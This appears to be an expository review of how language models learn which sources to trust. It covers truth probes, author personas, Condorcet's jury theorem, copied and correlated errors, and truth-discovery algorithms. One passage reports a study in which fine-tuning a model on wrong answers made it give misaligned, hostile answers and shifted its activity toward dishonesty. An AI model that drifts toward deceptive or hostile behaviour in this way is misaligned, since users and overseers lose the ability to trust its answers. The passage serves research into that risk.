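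Consider the model's loss on the second answer when $m$ is large. If the model ignores the first fact, it should give the correct answer a probability of about $\rho$ and every other answer about $(1-\rho)/m$. Its average loss is then

$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{m} \;=\; H_2(\rho)+(1-\rho)\log m$$

where $H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. A model that knows which kind of example it is reading has no loss on the true ones. On the false ones it can only guess, with a loss of $\log m$, so its average is $(1-\rho)\log m$. Recognising unreliable examples therefore lowers the loss by $H_2(\rho)$. The gain is largest, at 0.693, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true, it is only 0.056.

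To recognise a false example, the model has to compare the first answer with the one it has memorised, so it needs to learn the facts first. A one-layer model trained on 99% true examples followed this order. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it still gave the memorised answer a probability near 1 after a false first statement. Its internal activity separated true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time it became less confident in the memorised answer after a falsehood.

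Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in a simplified version of this model. Its internal signals for a subject and an answer partly cancel only when the answer is correct. The next step rescales the total to a fixed length, which strengthens the prediction of the second answer after a true statement and weakens it after a false one.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual sentence, Llama 3 8B gave the correct final word a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's internal activity towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again after false sentences, which suggests that a truth-related signal was involved. The drop alone would not show this, because a model could also produce it by continuing a pattern of wrong answers.

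The two phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. After 3,000 steps, it recalled 24% of the tested facts, and a simple classifier applied to its internal activity scored 0.59 at telling true contexts from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. By the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. They rose together for much of training, probably because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that the rescaling step created the signal in Pythia, so the toy model shows one possible mechanism, which large models may not use.

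### Learning kinds of author

Style and subject matter can also show that a text is unreliable. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models group sources into personas, clusters of authors who share features such as formal writing and agreement on certain facts. The BBC and *The New York Times* might belong to one persona and conspiracy sites to another. The model would infer from a question which persona is likely to answer it, and answer as that persona would. This fits the earlier finding that agreement on one set of invented biographies changed which writing style a model favoured on others.

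Joshi and colleagues first tested whether they could use a model's internal activity, before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be truthful. They used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and questions from TruthfulQA. A classifier given only the activity produced by the question predicted the answer's truthfulness with an F1 score of about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable.

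They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced them to 9.8%. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model could not have succeeded by memorising answers. Joshi and colleagues think training moved it towards a truthful or untruthful persona.

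A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that the model learned to deny things, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, a gain within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%. The evidence that untruthfulness generalizes to other topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

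Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that training a model on false answers can affect much more than its factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or hostile behaviour. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. The model's internal activity also moved in directions associated with dishonesty and overconfidence. The persona account would predict these results if the model associates confident falsehoods with a particular kind of author.

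Joshi and colleagues ran the clearest test of the role of the training text, using an artificial arithmetic. Every equation began with the name of its source, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, so 3 op 2 might equal 5 or 1. The researchers trained the model on some sources' equations with only three of the four operators, then had it complete those sources' equations with the fourth. When the other sources formed a mostly right group and a mostly wrong group, the model gave the right answer for a source that had been right on the first three operators. When each of the other sources was right about a different mixture of operators, the model gave a wrong answer for that same source, because the source most similar to it was wrong on the fourth operator.

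But the researchers chose each operator's "true" meaning at random, so nothing in the arithmetic made one group truthful. The model learned that there were two consistent groups and which sources belonged to each. It would have learned much the same thing if the researchers had swapped the names "true" and "false". To prefer the accurate group, a model needs further information, such as explicit tags on its sources or later training on correct answers.

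Such training may need to change relatively little in the model. Joshi and colleagues could usually recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever group a source belonged to. The model seems to calculate both answers and then select one.

### The dispute over internal truth signals

In these experiments, researchers show a model statements they have labelled true or false, record its internal activity, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from that activity. If one probe works on many topics, the model may have a general representation of truth. In Llama 3 8B, a probe separated true from false statements in Ravfogel and colleagues' dataset with more than 95% accuracy.

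Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think most probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that true and false lie at opposite ends of one scale, which leaves no place for statements the model knows nothing about. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A person can check on a map whether Bissau is in Congo, but the model may never have read about Bissau. The third is that the signal appears at the last token of a statement, but it may be stronger earlier.

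One study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often classified these as true or false with high confidence, even when the method allowed them to give no verdict. The probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another.

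Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that reads every token and has a third category, "neither". It was more accurate and transferred better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so falsehood was represented as more than a lack of truth. Shifting a model's activity along the "true" direction raised the probability of correct words more than that of random ones, and the effect was almost three times as large as with one of the standard probes. These results support the existence of a truth-related signal, but only for short statements about two things. The invented names used as examples of "neither" may also be a poor substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

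Other researchers disagree about how general the signal is. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it appears in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning problems, and that instructing a model to judge correctness changes it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that general and topic-specific signals coexist, but that the general ones may not help make a model's answers truthful. That possibility is hard to reconcile with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's intervention, although the two studies used different methods to find the signal.

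The signal would be of little use for detecting falsehoods if it only reflected what a model was about to write. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested them on claims that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the reading for these old beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time when challenged. A more intensive form of character training raised the reading by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time. So a model can state a falsehood fluently while the signal still marks it as false, but more intensive training can begin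 to move the signal too.

### Truth or majority opinion

The aether does not exist and modern physics does not use it, so almost any recent text that discusses it will treat it as a mistake. A probe that tracked modern majority opinion would therefore give the same reading as one that tracked truth. Most of the evidence has this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer in their toy world as the one that appears most often, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that probes probably detect an overlap between accepted beliefs and objective facts.

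Testing whether a model has learned what is true or only what sounds true requires statements on which common belief is wrong. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using copies of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at different stages of pretraining. They showed each copy examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then asked about misconceptions and about surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on these questions.

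Its performance rose and fell repeatedly during training. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tests that had a misleading shortcut. In one, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, but the next correct answer did not continue the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same training run. A model may therefore separate truth from plausibility at one point in training and fail to shortly afterwards, so one successful test is weak evidence of a lasting ability.

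Training on consistent falsehoods can also change which claims the signal marks as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent events whose real outcomes the model already favoured, and trained it on a false outcome for each. One set of training texts came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other set described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. Both sets made the model state the falsehood, but after training on the second, the probe scored the false outcome as truer than the real one in most cases. This resembles Krestnikov's result with coherent errors, but in a much larger model and with ordinary language.

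The signal therefore seems to depend on what the training text supports consistently, which is often the truth and often the majority view. It could be more accurate than a simple majority if models do group their sources. Suppose most pages give a painter's birthplace as Lyon, but the pages that give Geneva come from sources that match the rest of the corpus on nearly everything else. A model that had learned to recognise those sources could reasonably give Geneva more weight than its share of the pages. None of these experiments tests such a case directly, and the same process would give extra weight to an error that otherwise reliable sources had copied from one another.

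## Why a vote or an average across sources can be wrong

Counting sources is often a good way to find the truth. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members, but web text often doesn't meet the conditions his proof requires.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose $n$ sources answer a yes-or-no question, where $n$ is odd so that there are no ties. Each source is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

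$$M_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With five sources that are each right 60% of the time, the probability that exactly three are right is 0.346. It is 0.259 for four and 0.078 for five, which makes 68% in total. Larger groups do much better:

| Accuracy of each source | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
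| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% | under 0.1% |

As the group grows, the share of sources that are right settles close to $p$. The majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right if $p$ is even slightly above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is slightly below.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, when a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer from a large group of sources will be right as long as each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one.

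Condorcet also assumed that all sources are equally accurate. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so ignoring the two weaker sources would be better.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, confidence in the majority should depend on its lead in votes, not its percentage of the vote. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) re-examines this result. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are $(p/(1-p))^{d}$, where $p$ is each source's accuracy and $d$ is the lead. At 60% accuracy, a lead of ten votes gives odds of about 58 to 1, whether the count is 10 to 0 or 505 to 495. But a thousand independent sources with 60% accuracy would almost never split 505 to 495, so anyone who saw that count should doubt the assumptions.

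By the same formula, if seventy pages give a painter's birthplace as Lyon and thirty give Geneva, the odds in favour of Lyon are about 11 million to one. Real web pages rarely justify that much confidence, because they are rarely independent.

### Copied claims

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the effect of copying with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five. Source 4 copies Source 3 exactly, and Source 5 copies Source 3 with one change.

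| Researcher | Source 1 (correct) | Source 2 | Sources 3 and 4 | Source 5 | Vote of Sources 1–3 | Vote of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | Microsoft | MIT | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin (wrong) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
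| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | Tie | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Google | Washington (wrong) |

A vote among the three independent sources is right for four of the five researchers and tied for Carey. Adding the two sources that copy Source 3 makes the vote wrong for three researchers, because Source 3's answers, which are right for only two researchers, now account for three of the five votes.

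Removing the copies would solve the problem, but they are hard to identify. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three researchers without any copying, because accurate sources tend to agree. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to a teacher who notices the same wrong answers on two students' quizzes. But someone comparing websites usually doesn't have an answer key, as the teacher does. Copying is also harder to spot when a site copies only part of another site's content, reformats it or updates it late.

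Errors can spread particularly quickly in news because many outlets publish reports from the same agencies. Berti-Equille and colleagues mention an obituary of Steve Jobs that went out to thousands of corporate clients in August 2008, while he was alive, and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines that made its shares fall sharply. The publisher soon retracted the obituary, but a retraction may not reach every site that repeated the original. If a corpus includes those sites, a vote across its sources counts one newsroom's mistake many times.

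### Shared errors without copying

Sources that have never read one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If you knew the defendant was innocent and the first ten jurors had voted guilty, you would expect the eleventh to vote guilty too. The votes are therefore not independent, even if the jurors never speak to one another.

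Let $m$ be the probability that the shared evidence points to the truth, and let $p$ now be the probability that a source interprets it correctly. A majority can be right in two ways. Either the evidence is good and most sources interpret it correctly, or the evidence is misleading and most misinterpret it:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = m\,M_n(p) + (1-m)\,(1-M_n(p))$$

If $m$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.7, a single source is right 62% of the time and a majority of five is right 70% of the time. A majority of 101 is right 80% of the time, which is the ceiling, because extra sources can correct mistakes in interpreting the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself. If the sources were independent and each still had 62% accuracy, a majority of five would be right 72% of the time and a majority of 101 would be right 99% of the time.

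Condorcet's theorem can fail even if we consider only cases with the same shared evidence, where the sources are independent. In some of those cases the evidence is misleading and most sources are wrong, so the majority becomes more certain to be wrong as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and considers the two assumptions almost never justified together.

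A similar limit applies to averages of numbers. If each source's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent sources that would give an equally precise mean. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand sources give a slightly less precise mean than four independent ones.

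### How often language models share mistakes

The models that write AI-written pages often make the same errors, so pages with different wording, publishers and dates may not be independent sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

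Comparing models with random choice can overstate how much they share errors, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. The differences between models are harder to dismiss. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they had the data, architecture. A web full of text from better models could therefore contain fewer mistakes but more agreement on the ones that remain.

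*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise that number to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

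The answers counted as correct in this test came from a majority vote of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be the people's mistakes. But more models don't seem to help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used related tasks and found that 32 models were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes by a similar measure.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, though 15 random guessers would also often include a correct one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which explains why the vote did worse than the best model.

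Voting between models can still work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, the most common answer among independently trained models can be better than the one picked by a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. The paper attributes this to less correlated errors. That seems plausible for mathematics, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways. Errors may be more correlated on a multiple-choice question if it has only one tempting wrong answer.

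### Blended answers

A vote returns an answer that some source gave, but a mean may not. For the painter whose birth year was either 1840 or 1860, the mean of the two years is 1850. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google's top results gave Mount Everest's height as 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most common answer was 29,035, but the survey treats Wikipedia's 29,029 as correct. The mean of the three figures is 29,022, which none of the pages gave. It is 7 feet from Wikipedia's figure, while the most common answer is 6 feet from it.

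The median, or middle value, of the three figures happens to be 29,029. A median is less sensitive than a mean to one extreme value, and with an odd number of sources it is always one of the figures they gave. It is still wrong if more than half of the sources are wrong in the same direction.

Means work well when sources overestimate about as much as they underestimate. Suppose many people independently estimate the size of a crowd. Their errors will largely cancel out, and a figure that nobody gave may be the best available. But if they all share a bias $b$, the expected squared error of the mean is

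$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

and more sources reduce only the second term. If the organisers of a march inflate attendance by 10,000 and every newspaper starts from their figure, the average newspaper estimate will be about 10,000 too high.

Blending is riskier with statements, because a compromise between a true account and a false one may also be false. A rumour in the late 1990s linked the MMR vaccine to autism. A writer who looked for a middle position between the rumour and the medical evidence might conclude that the vaccine causes autism in a small number of children. This is still false, and some readers may find it more believable than the rumour because it sounds moderate.

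### Majority votes on linked claims

Even if every source is consistent, voting on one claim at a time can produce a set of answers that contradict each other. Suppose three biographies discuss the same painting:

| Biography | Painter's birth year | Year of the painting | Painter's age at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1840 | 1865 | 25 |
| B | 1840 | 1860 | 20 |
| C | 1835 | 1860 | 25 |
| Majority | 1840 | 1860 | 25 |

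Each biography's arithmetic is correct, but the majority votes on each fact produce a painter who was born in 1840 and was 25 in 1860. A program that built an encyclopedia entry from these votes would introduce an arithmetic error that is in none of the biographies.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a legal version of this problem. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds that the contract was valid but that the defendant kept to it. Another finds that the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract wasn't valid. The third finds that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges accept that the contract was valid, and two accept that there was a breach, but two also conclude that the defendant is not liable.

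List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any combination of consistent opinions, give everyone equal weight, and apply the same rule to every claim, using only the votes on that claim. No such method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of conclusions when the claims include two separate statements and the claim that both are true.

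The judges could vote only on the two premises and deduce the verdict, which would make the defendant liable, or vote only on the verdict, which would not. The better choice depends on which questions the judges answer more accurately. For the biographies, a program could take the most common value for each of the two dates and calculate the age, giving 20. This is sensible if the biographers got the dates from records and worked out the age themselves, but nobody can tell from the votes whether they did.

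### Why agreement needs an outside anchor

Suppose the seventy pages that give Lyon are independent and correct, while the thirty that give Geneva contain a copied mistake. Now suppose instead that a publicity agent planted the Lyon story on seventy sites, and the thirty pages that give Geneva are correct. The hundred answers are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the answers must reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one.

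More questions do not necessarily help. Suppose source $i$ answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a_i$, and its answer to one of them is $x_i$. If the true answer is $t$, the probability of the observed answers is

$$\prod_{i:\,x_i=t}a_i\prod_{i:\,x_i\neq t}(1-a_i)$$

Reversing the true answer to every question and replacing each accuracy $a_i$ with $1-a_i$ leaves the factors unchanged. The observed answers are therefore equally probable in a world where the majority is usually right and in the reversed world, where it is usually wrong. Choosing between the two requires information that doesn't come from the sources' agreement, such as a birth certificate, a set of questions with known answers or a well-founded assumption that most sources are honest. Algorithms that weight sources by estimated reliability need such information too.

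*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) demonstrates the problem with majority voting, using 13 question-answering systems built on five language models. Six systems used a weak model and were right on 43–49% of a set of exam questions, while four used models from a stronger family and were right on 76–83%. A majority vote was right on about 62%. Giving each family a total of about one vote raised this to about 72%, because the six weak systems could no longer dominate the result.

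Berti-Equille tried the same correction on hundreds of other combinations of the 13 systems, using these questions. In randomly chosen combinations, it helped 98% of the time when the largest family was not the most accurate, and hurt 84% of the time when it was. Copying can even improve a vote. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best system raised the majority's accuracy from 61.2% to 80.8%.

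So it helps to know whether systems that agree with each other are better or worse than the rest. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that might show this without any correct answers. Across all the benchmarks combined, neither did much better than chance. But choosing the system that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy on the exam questions.

Discussion between models does not replace an anchor either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of small language models sometimes confidently agreed on false claims. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) gave models three reports, any of which could be wrong, about invented records such as the status of a warehouse dispatch. The researchers chose the true values at random, so models could not work them out from general knowledge. A model that compared the reports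 could only guess which to believe, but a program that read the original record was always right.

### The "surprisingly popular" method

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to identify a well-informed minority in a crowd, but it requires more than the crowd's answers. The researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

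They therefore also asked people to predict how others would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, the average prediction for "yes" was too high, and "no" was more popular than predicted. The method selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

To show that the predictions are essential, Prelec and colleagues constructed idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and a similar one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina:

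| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who answer yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two cases have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, and only the predictions distinguish them. In this model, people know how common each answer would be if the city were the capital and if it were not. "Yes" would be the majority answer about Philadelphia either way, at 95% if it were the capital and 67% if it were not. Since people don't know whether it is the capital, their predictions fall between those two figures. The actual vote of 67% is below the average prediction, so the answer must be no.

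Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% for general knowledge. On the art questions, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts this when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

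The method is difficult to apply to web text, because a page that names a painter's birthplace doesn't include a prediction of what other pages will say. Researchers have tried to replace such predictions with statistics on how often language models give the same answers. Berti-Equille tested two of these methods on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. They scored 52.6% and 55.3%, while a simple majority vote scored 65.0%. Berti-Equille had to rebuild both methods from published equations, so the originals might perform better, but the statistics do not seem to be a good substitute for people's predictions.

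Even with real predictions, the method selects the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that evidence may be misleading. People can also try to manipulate the method by predicting low support for the answer they want to win. Believers in a conspiracy theory often know that most people disagree with them, just as the people who knew about Harrisburg did. If a theory has more believers than the public expects, the method will select it, whether or not it is true. The proof that the method works assumes that people start with the same background beliefs and update them rationally on what they privately learn, an assumption that fits many public disputes poorly.

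### When averaging is reliable

Let $c$ stand for everything the sources have in common, including shared evidence and any text they copied. Let $s_k(c)$ be the probability that a source gives answer $k$ in those circumstances, and suppose that the sources are otherwise independent. With enough sources, the share that gives each answer will be close to $s_k(c)$. The conditions for a reliable result are then:

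1. **For a vote:** $s_{\text{true}}(c) > s_k(c)$ for every false answer $k$. The true answer must be ahead of each competitor after any copying.
2. **For a mean:** the expected value of a source's estimate, given $c$, must equal the true value. It isn't enough for the true value to be the most common one.
3. **For either one:** there must be enough separate sources. With two possible answers, a vote needs about 65 sources with 60% accuracy to be right 95% of the time, and about 6,800 with 51% accuracy.
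4. **For linked claims:** the method must vote only on claims that can't contradict one another and deduce the rest, or choose between complete accounts.

Whether the first two conditions hold depends on the subject, so a vote's accuracy on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A majority vote of Berti-Equille's 13 systems was right on 96.9% of school science questions but only 65.0% of questions in TruthfulQA, which covers popular myths.

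## Estimating how reliable each source is from its claims

A vote is more accurate when reliable sources count for more, but this requires knowing which sources are reliable. Truth discovery algorithms estimate reliability from the claims themselves. They treat a source as probably accurate if its claims are true, and a claim as probably true if accurate sources make it. Neither is known at the start, so the algorithms begin with a guess about one and use it to estimate the other. These methods descend from one that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate the error rates of several observers who classify the same cases.

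### The accuracy score

Let $A$ be a source's accuracy, the probability that a value it states is correct. Suppose that each question has one true answer and $n$ false ones, and that a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the false ones. The source then gives the true answer with probability $A$ and any particular false answer with probability $(1-A)/n$. Its statement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by the ratio of the two, $nA/(1-A)$. If the sources are independent and every answer was equally likely beforehand, the probability that answer $v$ is true is

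$$P(v)=\frac{\prod_{s\in S(v)}\frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}}{\sum_{v'}\prod_{s\in S(v')}\frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}}$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of sources that give answer $v$, and the sum covers all $n+1$ possible answers. An answer that nobody gives contributes 1 to the sum. The logarithm of each factor, $\log\frac{nA}{1-A}$, is the source's accuracy score. Adding up the scores behind each answer gives a weighted vote. A source that guesses at random has an accuracy of $1/(n+1)$ and a score of zero, so its vote has no effect.

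Dong and colleagues work through a case from their table of computer scientists' employers. Without the two sources that copy, the remaining three each name a different employer for Carey, so an ordinary vote is tied. Suppose the sources have accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are five possible false answers. The factors are 161.7 for UC Irvine, 7.5 for AT&T and 3.3 for BEA. Three possible employers that no source names add 1 each, for a total of 175.5. UC Irvine, the correct answer, therefore has a probability of about 0.92. The paper gives 0.9, with some errors in its intermediate figures.

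### Repeating the estimate

In practice nobody knows the accuracies beforehand, so the algorithm estimates them in a loop:

1. Give every source the same guessed accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Use the formula to calculate the probability of each answer to each question.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies stop changing much.

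Running this loop on the three sources' answers about all five researchers gives the following:

| Round | Accuracy of Source 1 | Accuracy of Source 2 | Accuracy of Source 3 | Probability of UC Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 92% |

Source 1 gains an advantage because at least one other source agrees with it about each of the four researchers other than Carey. That advantage then breaks the tie over Carey. By the eighth round, the estimated accuracies are almost the same as those in the worked case. If the loop continues, Source 1's estimated accuracy approaches 100%. That estimate is correct, but five answers are little evidence for so much confidence.

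The loop can also fail to single out the best source. In their survey of truth discovery, Li and colleagues use an example in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree about three of the politicians, and all three sources disagree about Gandhi. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about George Washington (Virginia) and with Source 3 about Barack Obama (Kenya), so Sources 2 and 3 match another source equally often. Yet the survey shows truth discovery selecting all six of Source 2's answers, including Hawaii for Obama, which is correct but in the minority.

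But these answers give no reason to prefer Source 2. Sources 2 and 3 each agree with Source 1 on one question and disagree with it on the other, so a loop that starts from equal accuracies must rate them equally. It can return Virginia and Kenya, or Maryland and Hawaii, but not the correct pair, Virginia and Hawaii. To get both right, it would need more questions or outside information, such as one birth certificate.

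The many versions of the loop differ in how they score sources and handle similar values. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 of them on real and synthetic data and found that none was consistently the most precise. The best choice depended on features of the data, such as how many questions each source answered and the number of conflicting values.

### Detecting copied claims

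The formula multiplies evidence from different sources, so its probabilities are far too extreme if some sources copied from others. To correct for this, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that one source copied from another.

They compare two explanations for each pair of sources. If the sources are independent, with accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$, they give the same true answer with probability $A_1A_2$ and the same false answer with probability $(1-A_1)(1-A_2)/n$. The second probability is usually small, because they would have to make the same mistake by chance. Now suppose that Source 2 copies a share $c$ of its answers from Source 1. The probabilities become

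$$A_1c+A_1A_2(1-c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-A_1)c+\frac{(1-A_1)(1-A_2)}{n}(1-c)$$

Suppose two sources each have an accuracy of 0.8, a copier copies 80% of its answers, and each question has five possible false answers. A shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while a shared false answer multiplies them by about 20. With a hundred possible false answers, a shared false answer multiplies the odds by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

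In the table of employers, Sources 1 and 2 agree on three correct answers and disagree on the other two, so the calculated probability that they are independent is more than 90%. Sources 3 and 4 share three mistakes and never disagree, so the probability of copying is more than 99.9%. The algorithm then multiplies each source's accuracy score by the probability that it supplied the answer independently. A copier keeps some influence, which is sensible because it may have checked some of its information or added some of its own.

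But the calculation depends on knowing which shared answers are false. If a source has many copies, the first round of voting can make its mistakes look true, and the copies then look like accurate sources that agree. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying from the first round, before the algorithm has settled on any answers.

They tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often gave different authors for the same book. The correct authors came from the covers of 100 randomly chosen books:

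| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Source accuracy | 79% |
| Copying | 83% |
| Source accuracy and copying | 87% |
| Source accuracy, copying and similarity between author lists | 89% |

The bookstores that others copied most were not especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied was right for only 58% of the books. The estimated accuracies were also somewhat too high. For the bookstores that the researchers could check, the best method's estimates averaged 0.607, while actual accuracy averaged 0.542.

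### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Most early tests of truth discovery used small collections like this one. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs at Google had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each fact consisted of a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

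At this scale, mistakes by the extraction programs were far more common than mistakes on the pages. For example, a program might infer a person's nationality from the phrase "the president of", which fails if the person is president of a company. An algorithm that attributed these mistakes to the pages would give accurate sites low scores.

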